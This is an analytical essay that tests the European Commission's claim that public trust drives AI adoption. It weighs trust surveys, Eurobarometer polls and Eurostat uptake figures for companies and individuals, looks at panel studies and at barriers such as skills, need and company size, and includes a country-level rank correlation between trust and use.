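# Does public trust drive AI adoption in Europe? Polls and uptake data

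## The claim about trust, and how trust and use are measured

European Union policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rests partly on the economic argument that people and companies will use more AI if they trust it, and that European firms will sell more AI if theirs is trustworthy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has made this argument since 2019, including when it proposed the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. Polls of Europeans' views on AI and official counts of the people and companies that use it allow a test of the argument, within limits that come mostly from how each source defines trust and use.

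### The Commission's argument

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper of 8 April 2019, is an early and full statement of the claim that trust drives adoption. The Commission warned that applying AI unreflectively would lead to "reluctance by citizens to accept or use it". It called ethical AI "a win-win proposition", because respect for fundamental rights makes the public more willing to accept AI and also "increases the competitive advantage of European AI companies". It expected trustworthy AI to become a brand that would extend European firms' reputation for safe, high-quality products to software. The passage cites no survey or sales figures, and the Commission itself called the result a promise that a pilot phase would help products to fulfil.

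EU documents define trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. An expert group appointed by the Commission produced the definition and broke it down into seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group's guidelines were not binding. The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 named lack of trust, alongside lack of investment and skills, as a main factor holding back uptake, and proposed binding rules as part of the remedy.

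The argument has continued since those rules were passed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that she wanted AI to be everywhere in Europe and that "AI needs the confidence of the people". Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares her speech with the polls. By October 2026 the emphasis had shifted slightly. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), which reports on a Commission survey, describes the AI Act as a law that protects rights while "supporting uptake, investment and innovation", and that partly addresses obstacles such as legal uncertainty. Legal certainty could increase adoption without increasing trust, because a company might buy AI once it knows who is liable for mistakes, even if it trusts the technology no more than before.

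### Two claims, and what each predicts

The Commission claims that trust raises uptake, meaning the share of people or companies that report using AI in a stated period. It also makes a separate claim, which people often confuse with the first, that trustworthiness gives European suppliers an advantage in the market.

If trust raises uptake, people who trust AI should use it more than people of the same age, skills and occupation who do not trust it. Use should also grow after trust grows. Non-users who give their reasons should often cite privacy, safety or fairness, and less often say they do not need AI. If use rose rapidly while trust stayed flat or fell, that would count against the claim, but not decisively, because use might have risen faster with more trust.

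A correlation between trust and use is weak evidence that trust drives adoption. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may come to trust it because it works (reverse causation). Youth, education or an office job could also raise both trust and use. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or run an experiment that changes only trust. None of the surveys below does either.

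The claim about market advantage needs different evidence. It would have to show that buyers choose a European product over an equally good foreign one, or pay more for it, because it meets European standards, and that European suppliers gain sales as a result. Opinion polls cannot show this. Even if trust raises uptake, European suppliers may not gain an advantage. The AI Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, so any customers it reassures may buy from whichever company already has the best product. Both claims also assume that people can tell trustworthy AI from the rest, which is far from obvious when few buyers ever inspect how the software works.

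### What the opinion surveys ask

Survey researchers use the word "trust" for at least two things. Willingness to trust is the share of respondents who say they are prepared to rely on AI systems, which may differ from the share who actually do. Perceived trustworthiness is how competent, safe and fair respondents believe AI systems to be. People can have one kind of trust without the other. A patient may think a hospital's diagnostic software is very competent and still refuse to let it decide on an operation, while a student may think a chatbot is unreliable and still use it daily because its mistakes do little harm. If the Commission is right that trust drives use, willingness to trust should predict use better than perceived trustworthiness does.

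The largest academic source on trust and use is a pair of surveys by Nicole Gillespie and her team, with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The later one, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about a thousand per country, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each respondent read a definition of AI adapted from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code or other content on request), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general.

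Because of that random assignment, an overall figure for trust in AI from this survey combines attitudes to chatbots, which people choose for themselves, with attitudes to medical and hiring software, which other people mostly choose for them. The overall figure could therefore be low even where chatbot use is heavy. A national figure for generative AI alone would be based on roughly 250 people.

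The earlier survey covered 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Only five are in the EU: Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Any trend in European trust based on the two surveys therefore leaves out all of the EU's south and most of its east. The two samples were also drawn independently, so comparing them can show that a country's average trust changed, but not whether the people who took up AI were the ones whose trust changed.

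KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 study. KPMG sells advice on AI, including how to govern it, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that trust is scarce and valuable. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the research independently. The funding is a reason to read the study's recommendations with more caution than its percentages.

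The EU institutions have their own poll, the Eurobarometer. The polling company Verian conducted Special Eurobarometer 554, on AI and the future of work, in April and May 2024 for the Commission's employment department. Special Eurobarometers normally involve about a thousand interviews in each of the larger member states. Respondents to the 2024 survey mostly reacted to statements, such as that robots and AI need careful management, or that they steal people's jobs. The second statement appears in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which reproduces it from the EU's open data portal.

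Neither statement measures willingness to trust. A person can think that AI needs careful management and still use it every working day. The poll is better evidence of what Europeans expect and fear from AI than of whether they would rely on it. A separate poll, Special Eurobarometer 557, asked explicitly about trust in September and October 2024, but only in scientific research done with the help of AI. The Commission polled the public again in February and March 2026 for a Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, its programme of digital targets for 2030.

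These dates limit what the polls can show about the AI Act. Its bans on certain uses and its duty on companies to make sure staff understand AI have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, a data note from the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, and in July 2026 the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed an amendment that defers the duties for high-risk systems. Gillespie's team had finished its fieldwork before any duty applied. The polls can therefore help show whether trust is correlated with use, but they provide very little evidence about whether the Act produces trust.

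### How Eurostat counts users

The main source on AI use, as opposed to attitudes, is Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It publishes two yearly surveys, one of companies and one of individuals, which national statistical institutes carry out with public money. Eurostat measures enterprise AI use as the share of companies with 10 or more workers that use at least one AI technology on a fixed list. In 2025 the institutes sampled 157,000 of about 1.53 million companies (Eurostat, 2025). They usually collect the answers online in the first half of the year.

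About 83% of those 1.53 million companies have fewer than 50 workers, and the AI figure gives every company the same weight, so a bakery with twelve staff counts as much as a carmaker. A company that uses AI only to transcribe meetings also counts as much as one that uses it to run a production line. The survey omits farming, mining, finance, education and health care. The figure that most debates about European uptake begin with therefore excludes banks and hospitals, where trust in automated decisions is an obvious concern.

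The list itself is a matter of law. For 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1883* (2024) names eight technologies:

- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or program code
- generation of pictures, video or audio
- recognition of objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
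- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones

The same regulation contains an optional question for companies that considered AI but did not adopt it. They can choose from eight reasons: cost, lack of expertise, incompatible equipment, poor data, privacy, unclear legal consequences, ethical considerations, and AI being of no use to them. Companies can select every reason that applies, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Distrust is not on the list. Privacy, legal and ethical concerns are the closest options, but treating them as distrust is an interpretation. The usual percentages are based on a group that made up only 11.1% of companies in the survey's scope in 2025, according to the AI Council at BCCI's reading of Eurostat's database. The question leaves out companies that never considered AI, perhaps because they distrusted it from the start.

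The survey of individuals covers people aged 16 to 74 and records whether they used generative AI in the previous three months. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026) analyses it together with the company survey. Eurostat added the questions on generative AI in 2025, so the EU has no official figure from before ChatGPT.

Both surveys depend on respondents knowing that they use AI. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides for a symposium of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists this among the main difficulties, because so many products now include AI, or claim to, that it is hard to say what counts. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from an expert group, recommends that household surveys ask only about conscious use. That is sensible for a questionnaire,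 but it means that someone who distrusts AI, avoids chatbots and reads machine-written summaries without noticing will count as a non-user.

### Uptake across the EU

The share of EU enterprises using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, according to the Eurostat figures in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). There is no figure for 2022. Almost all of the growth came after 2023. According to data.europa.eu, 32.7% of individuals had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey.

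Part of the last increase in the company series comes from a broader definition. The AI Council at BCCI notes that the 2025 total covers eight technologies, while earlier totals covered seven. An older Eurostat label, which the data service AllThatStats reproduces, supports this. It combines seven technology codes, and none of them appears to cover pictures, video or audio. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that this category was the second most common use in 2025, at 9.5% of companies.

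The change in definition would have added only companies that generate pictures, video or audio and use nothing else on the list. In 2025, 11.8% of companies used AI to analyse written language, so that year's share under the old definition must lie between 11.8% and 20.0%, a range too wide to be of much use. Most of the rise is probably real, because a company that generates images is likely to generate text as well, and because the national figures now available for 2026, which cover the same eight technologies as 2025, have risen steeply again.

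As of early December 2026, Eurostat's latest EU-wide figure is for 2025. It usually releases new results in December or January, but some national offices have already published theirs for 2026. In Germany, 37% of companies with 10 or more workers use AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, the share reached 55% in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The German series closely matches Eurostat's, which put Germany at 25.97% in 2025, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) shows that the list of technologies did not change between the two years.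 Two countries cannot represent the whole EU, but in both, the latest yearly gain is larger than the 6.5 points that the EU as a whole added in 2025.

The widely cited figure of 42% does not belong in this series. It comes from a Eurobarometer that the Commission published on 14 October 2026, and it is the share of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies (those slightly larger than medium-sized) that reported using AI and algorithmic management. Algorithmic management means digital systems that help managers organise staff, for instance by drawing up schedules or tracking performance. Such systems can run on AI, as EUbusiness explains, but they need not. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes the result as companies using AI "or" algorithmic management. On that reading, a warehouse that draws up its rota with simple rule-based software would count towards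 the 42%.

The sample differs too. Larger companies use AI more, so a poll with many medium-sized and mid-cap firms will give a higher share than Eurostat's figure, in which small firms dominate. A year's growth explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If use across the whole EU had risen by Germany's 11 points since 2025, Eurostat's figure would now be near 31%. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) also reports that most of the users in the poll called their use limited and experimental. The poll's 42% and Eurostat's 20.0% for 2025 therefore don't show that European companies doubled their use of AI in a year.

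## The case that low trust holds AI back

Nicole Gillespie, who leads the Melbourne surveys, describes public trust in AI and its safe use as "central to sustained acceptance and adoption" in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne's announcement of the 2025 results. Plenty of people will try a free chatbot they distrust, so the claim is easier to defend if "sustained" refers to whether they keep using AI and let it do more for them.

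The argument for Europe is roughly that people who trust AI use it more, and that Europeans trust it less and use it less than people in India, China or Brazil. Many Europeans' doubts are about safety, privacy and misuse, which the law can address, and people who have confidence in the laws and institutions around AI are much more likely to trust it. If a government visibly makes AI safer, more people should therefore use it. Surveys give some support to every step except the conclusion, which holds only if trust causes use.

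### Trust and use in 47 countries

Gillespie and colleagues report that 46% of respondents in the 2025 survey were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% used AI regularly. This included people who used AI every few months, and only 38% used it weekly or daily.

These figures seem to weaken the argument, because at least 20% of all respondents, or about three in ten regular users, must have been using AI without being willing to trust it. The survey asked some chatbot users about hospital software, but that alone does not explain the gap, since only 44% of respondents who answered questions about generative AI were willing to trust it.

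Even so, people who trusted AI used it more often. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 23% of their variation (the square of the correlation). That is substantial for an opinion survey, but it leaves most of the differences in use unexplained. Use was slightly more strongly correlated with trust than with people's expectations or experience of benefits, for which the correlations were 0.40 to 0.41. Among employees, the correlation between trust in AI for work and frequency of use at work was 0.46.

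The gap between richer and poorer countries fits the argument too. In advanced economies, as the International Monetary Fund defines them, 39% of people were willing to trust AI and 58% used it regularly. In emerging economies the shares were 57% and 80%. The survey covered 22 EU countries, all of them advanced economies except Hungary, Poland and Romania. As a group, they look much like the rest of the rich world. A simple average of their national figures puts regular use at about 58% and trust at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, just below the midpoint, where people are neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI.

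Online samples in emerging economies contain too many graduates, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education. Gillespie attributes both the higher trust and the higher adoption in emerging economies to the greater relative benefits that AI offers people there. If she is right, usefulness may be raising both trust and use, which would weaken the argument that trust drives adoption.

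In the same survey, 65% of respondents worldwide thought AI systems were technically able to provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. The AI Act tries to improve this second part of perceived trustworthiness.

The team's previous study, published in 2023, reached similar conclusions about why people trust AI, but its survey responses predate ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest. In the 17 countries that both studies covered, 52% of respondents were willing to rely on AI systems in late 2022, compared with 43% two years later.

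### What predicts trust in the Melbourne model

Gillespie and her team used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once. Researchers first draw a diagram of what they think influences what, and software then calculates how strong each influence must be to fit the survey answers.

In the study's diagram, four groups of factors influence trust. The institutional group combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use AI in the public's interest. The other three are the benefits people expect from AI, the risks that worry them, and their knowledge of AI, including training. Trust then influences acceptance (how far people approve of the use of AI) with a coefficient of 0.43. Each group also affects acceptance directly.

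| Influence | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and safeguards | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The first two columns of numbers come from Gillespie and colleagues. Each total is the effect on trust multiplied by 0.43, plus the direct effect. By this arithmetic, about 60% of the institutional effect on acceptance passes through trust, compared with about 30% of the effect of expected benefits. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 72% of the variation in acceptance.

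The 0.62 is the study's most encouraging result for the Commission, because it suggests that people trust AI when they think somebody competent is in charge of it, which a regulator can try to bring about. The tiny coefficient for perceived risks is more surprising. With the other influences held constant, worried people trusted AI almost as much as others did. Reassuring the public about particular dangers may therefore build less trust than giving it confidence in whoever is in charge.

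The model predicts acceptance of AI rather than use, which is a serious limitation for a question about adoption. Someone can approve of AI in hospitals without ever opening a chatbot. For use, the study reports only the simple correlation of 0.48, which does not control for benefits, knowledge or anything else. The model's "trust" also combines willingness to trust with perceived trustworthiness, so it cannot show which matters more.

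The high percentages also warrant caution. Confidence that companies will use AI in the public's interest is close in meaning to trust in AI, and a respondent who feels generally positive will probably score high on both. Some of the 0.62 may reflect that overlap.

There is also little sign so far that legislation produces the confidence that matters in the model. In the 17 countries with data for both years, people rated the adequacy of existing AI laws the same in 2024 as in 2022. In Germany, the share who thought them adequate fell from 41% to 31%, although the EU had adopted the AI Act in the meantime. The Act's duties did not yet apply, so these figures test only the effect of passing it. 80% of respondents said they would be more likely to trust AI systems if organisations had assurance mechanisms in place, up from 72% in 2022, but people often misjudge how they would react to something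 they have not experienced.

### What Europeans told the Eurobarometer

In the Commission's polls, many Europeans like AI and also want it controlled. In the 2024 poll, more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively and over 70% believed that they improve productivity, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). But 84% thought that AI requires careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace. At least 44% of respondents must have both viewed the technology positively and wanted it carefully managed, so a wish for control often goes with a favourable opinion. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights and skills, concluded that Europe must use AI "in a way that both helps workers and protects them".

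The 2026 poll came closer to asking what stops people from using AI. Respondents named privacy or data protection (39%), accuracy or incorrect information (36%), and ethical issues or misuse of generative AI tools (32%). The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) presents these as barriers "holding Europeans back from using artificial intelligence".

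That description is too strong. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026), which gives 37% for privacy, describes the question as one about obstacles to using *more* generative AI, so even a person who uses ChatGPT every day could name accuracy. The three shares add up to 107%, so respondents could choose more than one answer, as companies could in Eurostat's question. The results cannot show that privacy was the deciding factor for 39% of Europeans, or that any of them would use AI more if the worry disappeared.

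People with such worries may also have developed them by using AI. Someone who trusted a chatbot at first can start to doubt its accuracy after it invents a few facts. Meanwhile, HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026), a health-technology site's summary of the same poll, reports that 69% of existing users had increased their use over the previous year.

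When the poll asked respondents to choose between two approaches to regulation, 80% agreed that AI development should be carefully regulated for safety even if developers face some constraints, while 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible even at some risk to safety. This result is harder to dismiss than the 84% from 2024 because the question mentioned a drawback of regulation. However, that drawback fell on developers, and the question did not mention slower, more expensive or less capable tools for the respondents themselves.

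HTN reports that 51% of Europeans thought their digital rights were well protected in 2026, up from 44% a year earlier. Use of generative AI also rose that year, as the Commission's argument predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because use would probably have grown anyway as the tools improved.

### Does trust come before use?

Gillespie and colleagues state in an appendix that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred" from their data, but in the main text they call trust a "key driver" of acceptance and treat its correlation with use at work as a sign of its importance for adoption. The appendix is right, because they assume the direction of each effect in their model, and a good fit does not prove those directions correct.

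Trust in AI and use of it may have a common cause linked to income. In the same survey, 70% of people with high incomes had some AI training or education, compared with 18% of those with low incomes. High earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI, and more than 80% of them used it regularly, compared with less than half of low earners. Well-paid jobs that provide both AI software and training could explain part of this pattern.

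It is just as plausible that using AI leads people to trust it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) combined interviews with a survey of 115 people and concluded that "behaviour drives trust", because frequent users trusted the chatbot more. But neither this single survey nor the Melbourne study can establish which causes the other.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (2024), from Delft University of Technology, questioned students in the Netherlands who had already used ChatGPT, then questioned them again eight months later. Among the 222 students in the final sample, average use fell from 3.67 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale, and average trust fell from 3.84 to 3.08. Students who lost more trust also tended to reduce their use more. After adjusting for age, gender, and changes in how creepy students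 found ChatGPT and how much control they felt over using it, a difference of one standard deviation in the change in trust went with a difference of 0.386 standard deviations in the change in use.

This European evidence is useful, but it does not show whether falling trust reduced use or the reverse, because both changes cover the same eight months. A student may have lost trust in ChatGPT and then stopped using it, or stopped using it when a course ended and then trusted it less. A university that warned students against chatbots could also have reduced both trust and use.

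Students' use at the start correlated negatively with their use eight months later (−0.25), so heavier users at the start tended to be lighter users later. This is surprising because habits normally persist, and the study gives no explanation. Early enthusiasts may have lost interest, but until another study replicates the result, the 0.386 deserves less weight than its size suggests.

Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, at least measured trust well before the outcome. Zhang surveyed 524 Chinese students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Trust at the start predicted the intention to continue using generative AI 18 months later, with a coefficient of 0.400. But Zhang did not adjust for students' initial intention to continue, although the first questionnaire measured it. Students who trusted AI in 2024 may simply have been those who were already keen to use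 it and stayed keen. Nearly all the participants were women studying humanities or social sciences, and the outcome was an intention, not recorded use.

Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a better-designed study, in which a panel of Americans answered questions in six rounds about two months apart, with 1,007 people in the first round and 434 in the last. The analysis compares each person with their own average, which removes fixed differences such as schooling. It tests whether a rise in trust precedes a greater willingness to delegate in the next round. Ehrhardt registered these tests in advance, but his conference abstract gives no results.

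An experiment would be better evidence still. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,491 Americans on whether news about AI changes trust. Its outcome was trust, so it doesn't test whether trust affects adoption. That leaves the two student panels, and neither includes anyone who had never used AI, the group whose reluctance worried the Commission in 2019.

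### How deeply people use AI, and for what

Defenders of the trust argument can accept that many people use AI without trusting it. They can argue that trust has little to do with whether people try AI but determines how much they hand over to it. People need hardly any trust to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but they need much more to let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, book and pay for flights.

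Research on delegation gives some support to the idea that low trust holds AI back. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes frameworks in which people's decisions to delegate a task to AI depend on their trust, their motivation, and the task's difficulty and risk. It also cites a study of 248 people who used an AI agent as a daily assistant. Their trust depended on the quality of the agent's plan and how much they took part in carrying it out. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, participants trusted the chatbot to summarise, write code and find information, but not to cite references.

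Greater familiarity with AI may not be enough to make people rely on it more. WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI* summarises a six-round study of more than 1,000 Americans, apparently the panel that Ehrhardt describes. Over ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks and disclose information to AI, especially for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. This account is second-hand, but it fits the idea that people decide task by task what to delegate to AI.

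If trust works in this way, official statistics will miss most of its effect, because Eurostat counts a person who tried a chatbot once in three months the same as one who uses it all day. The 2026 Eurobarometer found that use at work varies widely, with 20% of Europeans using generative AI for work every day and 50% never doing so, according to The Brussels Times. Those figures do not show how much of the difference is due to distrust and how much to jobs in which a chatbot is of little use.

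Employees' use of AI also complicates the reply. Gillespie and colleagues found that 53% of employees were willing to trust AI at work, either by relying on its output or by sharing data with it. Yet 66% of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, though some had done so only rarely, and 48% had put company information into public AI tools. Nearly half also worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. That pressure may lead people to rely on AI more, and share more data with it, than their stated trust would suggest.

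## The case that need, skills and company size matter more

Most Europeans who do not use generative AI say they have no need for it. Companies that considered AI but do not use it cite a lack of expertise more often than any other reason. If these answers are accurate, making AI more trustworthy would win over only a small share of non-users. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked and who is asked.

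### Why people do not use generative AI

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports the main reason non-users across the EU gave for not using AI tools in 2025: 64% did not feel the need, 14% were not sure how to use them, 9% did not know of them and 7% had privacy or security concerns. About two-thirds of people aged 16 to 74 were non-users, so less than 5% of that age group avoided the tools mainly because of privacy or security.

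Spain's national statistics office, INE, recorded every reason that applied to each non-user. It found that 67.1% saw no need for the tools, similar to the share in the EU as a whole, but 43.8% cited privacy, security or protection and 43.4% did not know how to use them.

The two results are compatible. The Spanish shares, including those for other reasons and for not knowing that the tools existed, add up to 206.8%, so the average non-user gave about two reasons. When a survey asks only for the main reason, someone who sees no need for a chatbot and also worries about privacy can report only one of the two. In Spain, the shares for these two reasons add up to 110.9%, so at least 10.9% of non-users gave both, and the real overlap could be much larger.

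Supporters of the trust argument can quote the Spanish figure of 43.8% and sceptics can quote Eurostat's 7%, and both are true. The Spanish figure shows how common the worry is among non-users. Eurostat's is closer to the share of people who would start using AI if the worry went away, because someone with no use for a chatbot will probably not open one just because it has become more private.

However, some people who answer "no need" may distrust AI. *Individuals*, a page where the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) documents Eurostat's dataset, lists the possible answers: no need, not knowing that the tools existed, not knowing how to use them, concerns about privacy, security or safety, and "other". None mentions accuracy, so people who avoid chatbots because the tools make things up would have to choose "other" or "no need". People who distrust AI on principle may also never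 have found out what they could use it for.

The Spanish data offer some evidence that "no need" is not mostly a polite way of expressing distrust. Among people who don't use generative AI, 56.2% of those with less than primary education saw no need for it, compared with 75.9% of those with a doctorate. University-educated people trust AI more, according to Gillespie and colleagues, so if "no need" mostly meant distrust, it should become less common with education. This evidence is only suggestive, because highly educated people who still avoid generative AI may be unusually distrustful.

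Need and skills also fit the large age gaps in use. Eurostat found that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, but only 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Of the young users, 62% used it for school or university, and more than half of users in every age group from 25 to 64 used it for work. Pensioners have no coursework or job to use it for. Younger people also trust AI more, so trust could explain some of the gap. But among Spanish non-users, privacy worries differ little between students (40.1%) and pensioners (48.0%), while the share who don't know how to use the tools more than doubles, from 23.4% to 52.5%.

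### Why companies do not use AI

Among EU companies that had considered AI but did not use it in 2025, 70.3% cited missing expertise, 53.6% unclear legal consequences and 52.7% data protection and privacy, according to Eurostat data reported by the AI Council at BCCI. Only 17.8% said that AI would be of no use to them. These figures seem to support the trust argument much more than individuals' answers do, because companies cited legal and privacy concerns far more often than lack of need.

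However, the group made up only 11.1% of all companies in the survey's scope, while 20.0% used AI. The remaining companies, about 69%, neither used AI nor had ever considered it, and they did not have to give a reason.

Data protection was an obstacle for about 6% of all companies (52.7% of 11.1%). By the same calculation, legal uncertainty was an obstacle for about 6%, missing expertise for about 8% and lack of usefulness for about 2%.

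Even 6% is too high an estimate of how many companies would adopt AI if they stopped worrying about data protection. Companies could give several reasons, and those that also lacked expertise would still have lacked it. Since 70.3% of the group cited a lack of expertise, at most 29.7% of the group, or about 3% of all companies, can have cited data protection without also citing expertise.

Confusion about the denominator also leads to errors in the other direction. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute reports from the same survey that only 2.09% of medium-sized companies consider AI not useful, and concludes that the majority understand that it might be. Her percentages appear to be shares of all medium-sized companies, most of which never answered the question, so the figure doesn't show that the other 97.91% consider AI useful. She also finds Danish and Finnish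 companies self-critical for citing missing expertise more often than most, when their countries lead in adoption. More companies there may have considered AI, so more could say what stopped them.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of the group that cited data protection rose from 48.8% to 52.7%, while the share that cited lack of expertise hardly changed. Companies with easier problems may have started using AI and left the group, so the rise need not mean that companies became more worried. The Brussels Times reports that high costs and skill shortages were the barriers to wider use in the October 2026 Eurobarometer of small and mid-sized companies. The finding on skills is consistent with Eurostat's data.

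Nobody knows why the 69% never considered AI. Many of them probably saw no need, like most individuals who don't use it, but some may have ruled it out because they distrusted it.

### Company size and sector

In 2025, 17% of small companies (10 to 49 workers) used AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized companies (50 to 249) and 55% of large ones. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that smaller companies lagged behind larger ones in every country studied. AI World calculates that the gap between large and small companies grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. In relative terms, however, the gap has narrowed since 2021, when 28% of large companies and 6% of small ones used AI. Large companies were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI that year, and just over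 three times as likely in 2025.

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) suggests that AI is complex to introduce and that large companies gain more from it because of their scale and can more easily afford it. Trust is a less plausible explanation, since managers of large companies have no obvious reason to trust AI so much more than managers of small ones. Part of the gap between large and small companies comes from how AI use is measured. A company counts as a user if it uses just one of the listed technologies, and a company with 500 workers has many more places where someone might use one than a company with 12.

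Size may also help companies deal with distrust, because a large company has lawyers who can check a supplier's contract. But Markeviciute's figures suggest that worries about data matter more, relative to missing expertise, in larger companies. For every ten large companies that cited missing expertise, about nine cited data protection, compared with fewer than eight among medium-sized companies. These ratios are the same whichever denominator is used. If small companies acquired the skills they lack, privacy might be their next obstacle.

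The differences between sectors fit an explanation based on need. In 2021, 25% of information and communication companies used AI, as did 17% of those in professional, scientific and technical services, but no other sector reached 10%. These figures predate ChatGPT, but The Paper's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that large gaps between sectors remain. A software company has much more text and code to generate than a building firm does.

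### Trust and use by country

If trust strongly affected use, countries with more trust should, other things being equal, use more AI. The table compares average trust, on the Melbourne survey's seven-point scale, with Eurostat's figures for use in 2025. A dash means the country is not part of that comparison.

| Country | Trust in AI (1–7) | Companies using AI | People using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
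| Denmark | 3.8 | 42.0% | 48% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 37.8% | 46% |
| Sweden | 3.7 | 35.0% | 42% |
| Belgium | 3.7 | 34% | 42% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 26.0% | 32% |
| Estonia | 4.0 | 23.4% | 47% |
| France | 3.5 | 18.2% | 37% |
| Czechia | 3.6 | 17.6% | – |
| Italy | 3.9 | 16.4% | 20% |
| Greece | 4.1 | 8.9% | 44% |
| Poland | 3.8 | 8.4% | 23% |
| Romania | 4.1 | 5.2% | 18% |
| Ireland | 3.7 | – | 45% |
| Netherlands | 3.6 | – | 45% |
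| Spain | 4.3 | – | 38% |

The trust scores come from Gillespie and colleagues. Several sources reproduce Eurostat's company figures: Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), Inzonex's *Industrial AI & efficiency by country*, Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), the AI Council at BCCI and, for Belgium, the Warsaw business school SGH. The figures for individuals come from Eurostat and Euronews (2025).

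Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two rankings agree. It is 1 if the countries come in the same order on both, −1 if the order is exactly reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. Tied countries share the average of their ranks. Finland, for example, comes last of 12 for trust and second for enterprise use, so its d is 10 and its d² is 100.

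For companies, Σd² is 443 and n is 12, which gives ρ = −0.55. For individuals, Σd² is 533.5 and n is 14, which gives ρ = −0.17. Both coefficients are new calculations from the published figures, not results from Eurostat or the Melbourne team. Correcting for ties changes each by about 0.01.

The negative correlation doesn't establish that companies use more AI in the countries where people trust it less. With 12 countries, a coefficient usually has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to count as statistically significant, and this one shrinks to −0.31 without Finland and Romania. The 12 countries also include the four with the highest enterprise AI use and three of the four with the lowest, which probably exaggerates the correlation. Still, neither comparison suggests that more trusting EU countries use more AI.

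Companies can be much more likely to use AI in a country where fewer people are willing to trust it. In Finland, 38% of companies use AI, and 25% of people were willing to trust it. In Poland, 8% of companies use it, and 41% of people were willing to trust it. Bulgaria, which has the third-lowest enterprise use in the EU, was not in the Melbourne survey.

The same comparison would also count against skills. In the Melbourne survey, 34% of Danes, 31% of Finns and 24% of Swedes reported some training or education in AI, compared with 33% of Romanians and 29% of Poles. Self-reported training is a crude measure of skill, but these figures also give reason to doubt that national averages can settle the question for either side.

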